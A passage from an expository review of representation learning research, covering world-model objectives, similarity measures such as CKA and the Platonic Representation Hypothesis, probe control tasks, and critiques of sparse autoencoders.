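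The objectives were compared on the Manhattan data, with models trained on random routes for six passes instead of the one pass in the 2024 study. All three models in the table made legal next turns 100% of the time.

| Objective | Same continuations after two routes to the same state | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next eight tokens | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal vector | 0.71 | 95% |

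With next-token prediction alone, both scores were already higher than in the 2024 study, which suggests that some of the earlier incoherence came from stopping training too soon. The new objective helped further but did not produce a fully coherent map.

The extra task made a much larger difference on the version of the path-star task that puts a new graph in every prompt. In ordinary training, the model is given the correct path up to the node it has to predict, so after the hard first step it can get every token right by following the links. Models trained only to predict the next token mostly end up guessing the first step. With the extra task, transformers of the same design solved almost every graph, so the objective was clearly the obstacle. In ordinary language models with 1.3 billion parameters, though, the extra task raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests only from 58.8%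 to 59.2%.

Predicting internal states does not guarantee a faithful world model in practice either. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three systems that learn to predict how their internal representation will change after an action. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each system predicted many steps ahead, and the paper compared these predictions with the system's representation of what actually happened.

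Some systems earned high rewards despite poor predictions. One of them, TD-MPC2, also learns directly which actions lead to high rewards. When the researchers removed the parts that learn this and made it plan with its predictions alone, versions with accurate predictions did as well as before, but versions that had learned two of the tasks from camera images did much worse. A single image does not show how fast the pole is moving, and the systems that learned from images often estimated speeds badly. Versions given the true positions and speeds predicted better.

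## Do different objectives find the same structure?

In the medical scan example, reconstruction and joint embedding kept different components of the same data, but the numbers were invented. A more direct test is to apply several objectives to one real data set. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) does this with questionnaires from preschools in Cyprus.

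### Three objectives on one set of questionnaires

Teachers answered 139 questions about themselves, on subjects such as burnout, job satisfaction and confidence in their teaching, and 82 questions about each child's behaviour. Cao and colleagues combined the two sets of answers into 757 teacher–child pairs.

The researchers first used principal component analysis (PCA) on the children's forms alone to reduce each form to ten numbers. K-means then sorted the children into four groups, ranging from "High Adaptive Functioning" to "High Behavioral Risk". For contrastive training, the researchers used one encoder for teachers' forms and another for children's forms. They trained these with the InfoNCE loss, treating the two forms in each pair as partners. A joint objective combined this loss with the task of predicting the child's behaviour scores.

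To test matching, the team gave the model a teacher's form, ranked all 757 children by similarity to it and checked whether the child paired with that form was in the top ten. To test for behavioural structure, they sorted the children into four groups by their representations and compared the groups' behaviour scores. The F statistic in the table compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is about 1 for groups chosen at random.

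| Objective | Right child in top ten | F, social behaviour | F, classroom behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2.0% | 683 | 834 |
| Contrastive | 56.1% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive plus behaviour scores | 4.4% | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Guessing | 1.3% | about 1 | about 1 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the data contain two distinct structures and that each objective recovers a different one. The joint objective recovered a little of each but lost nearly all of the matching. A linear probe on its representations also predicted the children's difficulties slightly worse than always guessing the average.

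The team suggests that the two tasks compete for room in the representation. A simpler explanation is that the behaviour-score task dominated training at the expense of the contrastive task. The contrastive loss alone started at about 30 and the joint loss at about 5,061, so early in training nearly all of the joint loss came from the behaviour scores.

### What the matching score measured

The same teacher filled in both forms in each pair. A teacher who avoids the ends of a rating scale, or who judges everything harshly, may do so on both forms. The model could then match the forms by these habits without learning anything about how teachers affect children.

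The way the team counted pairs supports the same interpretation. All of a teacher's pairs contain the same teacher form, so the model ranks the children in the same order for each pair, and only one child can come first. With 96 teachers, the model could put the right child first in at most 96 of the 757 pairs (12.7%), and it did so in 55 (7.3%). The average teacher had about eight children in the data, so a model that recognised only who had filled in a form could place most of those children in the top ten.

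The paper also does not mention holding out any pairs for the matching test. The model trained on the 757 pairs for 300 passes and was then scored on the same pairs, so it may have memorised some. The reported 95% confidence interval for how often the model ranked the right child first, 6.7% to 7.5%, is too narrow. Even 757 independent pairs would give a range of roughly 5.5% to 9%, and pairs that share a teacher are not independent. Testing on new teachers would rule out memorisation, and having a second adult rate the children would help separate the children's behaviour from the teacher's rating habits.

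The behavioural groups are doubtful too. The team first compressed the children's forms with an autoencoder and looked for groups with HDBSCAN, which searches for dense clusters and can return none. HDBSCAN classified all 770 children as noise, meaning that they belonged to no group. K-means always returns as many groups as the user requests.

The large F values do not prove that the children fall into distinct groups, because the groups and the behaviour scores came from the same answers. Sorting adults into four groups by height would also produce very large differences in average height, although height varies continuously. The four groups of children differed mainly in degree, from well-adjusted to at risk, as they would if k-means had divided a continuous range.

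The study is still good evidence that objectives with different rewards can produce very different representations of the same answers, but it is weak evidence that the children fall into four types or that pupils' behaviour reflects their teachers' wellbeing.

### Measuring similarity between models

To compare many models, researchers need a measure that does not depend on a particular task. Two models may have different numbers of dimensions, so most measures compare the models' tables of similarities between inputs.

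Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most common. Let A and B be two models' tables of inner products for the same inputs, after centring. Then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose one model records only the colour of the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square from the section on pairs, placing red pictures at 1 and blue ones at −1. Another model records only their shape, placing circles at 1 and squares at −1. For each picture, the products in the formula are 1 with itself, −1 with the picture of the same colour, −1 with the picture of the same shape and 1 with the picture that differs in both. These add up to 0, so the two models have a CKA of 0. A third model that records both features, placing the pictures at the corners of a square,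 has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the other two.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less of the table. For each input, it lists the k inputs each model places closest and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. In the example, with k = 1, the red circle's nearest neighbour is the red square in the colour model and the blue circle in the shape model, so the overlap is 0. CKA depends most on the strongest eigenmodes, which usually reflect broad patterns, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest to each other.

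### Sixty-four vision models

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested whether two vision models that represent one set of images similarly also represent other sets similarly. They compared 64 models on 23 sets of images, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans.

For each set of images, they calculated the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of models. They then compared the sets two at a time, computing the correlation between their lists of CKA scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores for one set exactly predict the relative scores for the other. The average correlation was 0.76, so comparing models on one set of images is a useful but imperfect guide to how they compare on others.

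The training objective affected this consistency the most. Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between models trained to match images with text and models trained with class labels. Whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network (an older design that scans an image with small filters) made no significant difference, and size had only a small effect.

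Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, and that these categories carry over poorly to images that don't belong to them. But they also took the self-supervised representations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the model's output. The difference in layers could explain part of the result.

The objective was also correlated with the training data. Only image–text models had trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had used class labels. Models trained with various objectives on the smaller ImageNet-1k did not show the same low consistency as the ImageNet-21k models, which suggests that the objective itself matters. Only an experiment that trained models with each objective on the same images could properly separate the effects of objective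 and data.

Consistency is also different from similarity, since two models can be unlike each other on every set of images. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. On narrower sets, such as flowers, accurate models tended to have similar representations, perhaps because there are fewer ways to tell closely related classes apart.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

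Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that such differences should shrink as models improve. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the reality.

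"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks than a model that does one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, so large models should not end up with needlessly complicated representations that differ from each other.

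They also give a mathematical argument, based on the pointwise mutual information (PMI) that relates word vectors to co-occurrence counts. Suppose the world is a series of events, each of which has exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. A contrastive model treats observations that occur close together in time as partners. With enough data and capacity, its inner products satisfy

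f(xₐ)·f(x_b) = PMI(xₐ, x_b) + constant

If rain and lightning occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 10, or about 2.3. The value is the same whether we count images or sentences, because each event has one image and one sentence. A vision model and a language model would therefore end up with the same table of similarities, up to a constant.

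Real observations lose information. The caption "a dog" omits the dog's colour, and no photograph can fully convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect models to align only as far as the models' data contain the same information. Alignment between language and vision models did increase when they used longer, more detailed captions. The proof also covers only certain contrastive objectives.

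Part of their evidence came from 78 vision models. Those that did better on a set of 19 visual tasks were more alike. They also gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

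The objective still affected these results. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, aligned best with language models, and further training on image classification reduced their alignment. In theory, too, a low loss may not be enough to make models agree. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified network in which training can lead to perfect agreement, although most of the lowest-loss solutions do not agree.

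### Similarity between unrelated models

Raw similarity scores can be high even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, both of which become stronger as models grow.

One source of chance similarity is width, the number of dimensions d in a representation. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the table of inner products has large entries on its diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small entries elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike, even if the representations are unrelated. For n inputs, the CKA of unrelated representations is of the order d/n. In Gröger and colleagues' comparisons, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance similarity could be substantial.

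Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after random re-pairing. It is the geometric mean of the two models' effective dimensions divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions over which a representation's variation is spread. With 1,024 inputs, the average CKA after re-pairing is about 0.1 if both representations have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.5 if both have an effective dimension of 500.

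Neighbour overlap is much less affected. Each input in one model's list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other model's list by chance, so this is also the expected overlap, whatever the width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The overlap of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found was therefore about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, and two with 24 layers require 576. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to rise by chance, even if the models are no more alike.

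### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by measuring how high the score goes when the inputs are wrongly paired, such as images with the wrong captions.

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Calculate all the similarities again and record the highest.
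3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Put the 200 shuffled scores and T in order. For a 5% significance level, the threshold c is the 191st score from the bottom.
5. Calculate the corrected score, (T − c)/(1 − c), or use 0 if this is negative.

Shuffling leaves each model's vectors unchanged, so their width affects the shuffled scores as much as the real one. Taking the highest score after every shuffle also gives the shuffled scores the same advantage from searching many layers. The corrected score is still 1 for perfect similarity, but it is 0.20 when T is 0.60 and c is 0.50.

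The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. Grouped data need a shuffle that preserves the groups. In the Cyprus study, for instance, shuffling individual children would break up the classes and make the chance level look too low.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the plotted scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that focuses on the distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after correction.

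They therefore propose a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian after Plato's student Aristotle. It holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are or on the overall shape of the representation. The older hypothesis could still be true, since models that converged on the whole shape would also converge on the neighbours, but the corrected scores give it little support.

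### Neighbours in a larger crowd

How often two models agree on an item's nearest neighbour depends on how many candidates there are. In a small collection, a photograph of a red sports car may have only one other car to match, so a vision model and a language model will both match it to that car. With millions of candidates, the vision model may match the photograph to a car taken from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make.

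Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more candidates to the collection. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Overlaps between two vision models or two language models remained between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers instead set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

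Koepke and colleagues found support for this on ImageNet using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two models rank all the distances between inputs. Agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest eigenmodes of each representation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker modes, so those modes were not just noise. Longer captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

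They also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend, and the answer depended partly on how they measured ability. Among models that surpassed the 2024 study's strongest model on at least one benchmark, alignment with vision levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests increased, but it continued to rise somewhat with ability at predicting text.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from the change of scale. With k fixed, a larger collection makes the test harder because it tests agreement about closer neighbours. But their own measurements suggest that vision and language models also disagree about fine detail. As they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between the two kinds of model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random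 starting points barely changed, so the harder test does not lower every score.

### Links, distances and layers

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA because it is local and ignores exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences by using a measure that is global but also ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For points along a line, such as the five-node chain A–B–C–D–E, the tree joins each point to the next.

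The overlap between two models' trees rose with model size even after the shuffling correction. Across 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97. The team then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. When a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to 37%, both measures fell to less than 6% of their original values. Some fall was inevitable because the rule can only remove weight, but alignment also rose less clearly with model size, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

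In October, Shi and colleagues questioned how much global structure the trees capture. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the team could not establish whether the number of these shared links increased with model size.

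Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence against global convergence. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.50 at their middle layers, where the chance level is 0.10, and 0.48 at their last layers, where it is 0.45. The correction compares the highest real score, 0.50 from the middle layers, with the highest shuffled score, which is usually about 0.45 and comes from the last layers. The corrected score is then only 0.09, although the middle layers alone would get 0.44. If one layer's chance level grows quickly with model size, the correction can hide a real increase in similarity at other layers.

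This appears to have happened in some of the models. For the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. But when Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Two of the four families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend.

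Changing how the data were prepared had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values before scaling each vector to length one. With the chance level subtracted, the rank correlation between model size and CKA at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 with this limit and −1.00 without it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation went from 0.84 to −0.92 when the limit was removed. The shuffling correction does not protect against this sensitivity to extreme values, so the trend in neighbour overlap is less secure than its stability under shuffling suggests.

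### Two objectives that agree only on order

There is at least one case in which theory predicts exactly what two objectives will share. Shi and colleagues studied a simplified world with a finite number of inputs, comparing InfoNCE with another contrastive loss, the spectral contrastive loss. They proved that, with enough data, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the other loss, where t is the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The larger one is still larger, but no longer twice as large. The two models therefore agree on every input's neighbours and on the whole spanning tree, while their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

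In computer experiments that met the theorem's conditions, the models ranked all distances among eight test inputs in the same order in 94 of 96 cases, once they had about 17 billion examples. But after training on 500,000 small images, none of the 64 pairs of real networks matched even on neighbours, by the standard the team had set in advance. The formula also accounted for little of the difference between pretrained vision and language models. The theorem shows that models trained on two objectives can learn the same relations and still produce different distances, but this is not the main reason the real models differ.

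### Why agreement is not proof

Even perfect agreement between two models would not show that they had found something true about the world. According to the mathematical argument for convergence, models will agree on how often things occur together in their data. If most internet photographs of huskies show snow, and most of the captions mention it, a vision model and a language model may both place huskies close to snow. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to share broad categories.

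Agreement between models would be more informative if they were trained on independent data. Suppose a false connection has a 10% chance of appearing in a data set because of how people collected the data. It would appear in both of two independently collected data sets only 1% of the time, but two models trained on the same data set would share it 10% of the time. Models also share designs and training methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for systems that resemble human thinking could produce some convergence.

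*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If a model responds the same way to dogs and snowy scenes, its representation might stand for "dog", with some mistakes, or for "dog or snow", with none. Comparing similarity tables cannot show which is correct, because a second model that responded the same way would have the same table. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers still do not agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

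Two models can disagree and both be correct. If one of Liu and colleagues' planet models represents the ellipse and another represents the force, their similarity tables could differ considerably.

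## Structure created by the method of analysis

Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether a planet model represented force. A more powerful probe could have given a misleading answer. If the model represented only the masses and positions of the planet and the sun, a probe with several layers could learn to calculate Gm₁m₂/r² from them and output the force accurately, even if the model never computed it. Every other tool for looking inside a representation can add structure in a similar way.

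### Probes and random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. They proposed checking for this with a control task. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. The language model had never seen these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

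The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the largest one can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

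Judging probes by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to represent grammar best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which lets a probe memorise each word's usual part of speech.

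Random labels are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy on the control task is to memorise each word's label. A probe that can memorise may still have used grammar on the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model instead of a trained one, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity, meaning a small gap between accuracy on the real task and on random labels, is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but the size of the gap does not measure how much grammar is in the model.

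A good control removes the relation under study and leaves the other patterns in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate a model's successful internal states from its failed ones. If success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, a probe can score well by detecting the position. The study therefore shuffled the success and failure labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

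### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, a and b, and its output is 3a. A probe could read b perfectly, but changing b would not affect the output. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes as expected, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello model.

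An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret than one that changes it. If a model stores the same positive number in two variables, b and c, and outputs the larger of the two, setting b to zero changes nothing, even though the model uses the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Training a new probe after the removal shows whether the information is still there, and in this example the new probe would find it in c.

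### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that someone has thought to look for, while sparse autoencoders search for features without a predefined list. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. If so, a single unit contributes to many unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret.

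The autoencoder turns a model's activity x into a long list of numbers z₁, …, zₘ, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

plus a constant. Here d₁ to dₘ are learned directions, which researchers call the autoencoder's features. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. A variant called TopK has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero.

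The penalty can create features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might invent one word for the pair. Suppose a model represents the tree and the sidewalk as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. When both are present, two separate features have a total penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them, with strength 1.41, reconstructs the same activity with a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder may therefore report a "sidewalk with tree" feature that the model does not have.

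### How many true features they find

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for always outputting the average.

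When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of the data points and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 71%, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, since missing a very rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error. Explained variance could be high despite the poor recovery because a dictionary of 3,200 wrong directions still offers a huge number of ways to approximate a point in 100 dimensions.

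### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with ones partly prevented from learning. In one version, the directions d₁ to dₘ stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A third version had a random, frozen encoder, so the inputs that would activate each feature were largely fixed before training.

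The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column shows how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing the features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan and still answer that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
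|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature and a second use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

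The paper's claim that the frozen versions "match" trained ones is too strong. It rests on comparing the trained autoencoder with whichever frozen version scored best on each test, and the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different versions. Across three layers in two language models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

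The directions in the version that did best on editing were also far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still turn each direction a long way towards a real feature. With a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score was 0.68, compared with about 0.55 when the directions could not move. Even small movements therefore seem to improve the editing score considerably.

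The probing result is more damaging, because random directions scored nearly as well as trained ones. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, and the test uses the best one for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance.

### Features in untrained networks

Another control is to apply the whole procedure to an untrained language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In the larger models, features from the trained and random versions had similar interpretability scores. The scores fell close to chance only when the team replaced the input for each occurrence of a word with new random noise.

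The interpretable features found in a random network may come from the text it processes. The network receives the same input vector whenever the word "Tuesday" appears, so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature, and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network was never trained.

Heap and colleagues found that most features in random networks responded to one word or a few, whatever the layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The interpretability scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and an earlier study of chess models found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A feature that covers many different expressions of one idea is therefore better evidence of learning than a feature for a single word.

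### Testing the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for sparse autoencoders. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed badly. Both measure how deleting selected features affects a classifier, and in some settings their scores fell as the autoencoder received more training. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features of an artificial data set, and it ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on Spurious Correlation Removal.

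The other tests were better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers make. On the probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, two single scores must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. Chanin then trained four similar designs from three random starting points each. On several tests, a different design scored best from each starting point. The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, and even that had trouble separating similar designs.

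### Agreement between runs

If a sparse autoencoder finds a model's real features, two runs from different random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% were shared for a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

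Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide a model's activity, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. They also found that older designs, which use the penalty in the formula above, produced more similar features from run to run than TopK did. TopK's success on artificial data with equally common features therefore does not reliably predict how it behaves on real models.

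A larger study found more agreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. These autoencoders were smaller than those trained on Llama, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders agree more.

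Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the space. Two runs can find the same plane but different axes within it, just as size and brightness, or their mixtures u and v, can describe the same pictures. In such cases, only the plane is a finding about the model, because the individual features vary between runs.

Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same data almost equally well and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features of the other. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

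Peng and colleagues offer the strongest defence of the method. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a few basic features, and prove that larger autoencoders should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Autoencoders of different sizes, or trained on different texts, would therefore share the common features and differ only in the rare ones.

In tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features also appeared in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions. Some broad features that had split into narrower ones in medium-sized autoencoders returned in the largest.

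These results are hard to explain if the features are arbitrary, but they do not show that the models use the features. Heap and colleagues' work also suggests checking how well autoencoders trained on a random network agree, since they might agree to some extent just because different texts share many words and topics. The theorem's guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², it guarantees only on the order of √4,096 = 64 features for an autoencoder with 4,096, although Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered a much larger share.

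Sparse autoencoders can also be defended on practical grounds. Researchers use them to steer models by strengthening chosen features. An earlier benchmark found that this worked worse than simple alternatives, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports much better results when labelled data sets, rather than a language model's descriptions, determine what each feature means. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from wrong labels on usable features. Steering with features still did not fully match prompting the model.

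### Flat maps of many dimensions

Researchers often look for structure by drawing a representation as a flat map, which unavoidably introduces some distortion. Suppose four types of cell are all equally different from one another. In three dimensions, they can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but four points on a flat map can't all be the same distance apart. The best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. A viewer would wrongly conclude that each type is more similar to two of the others than to the third.

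The argument about such maps has been sharpest in single-cell genomics, where biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells with t-SNE or the similar method UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps are counterproductive for exploring biology. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the typical errors, including exaggerated gaps between clusters, lost differences in density and false paths of development.

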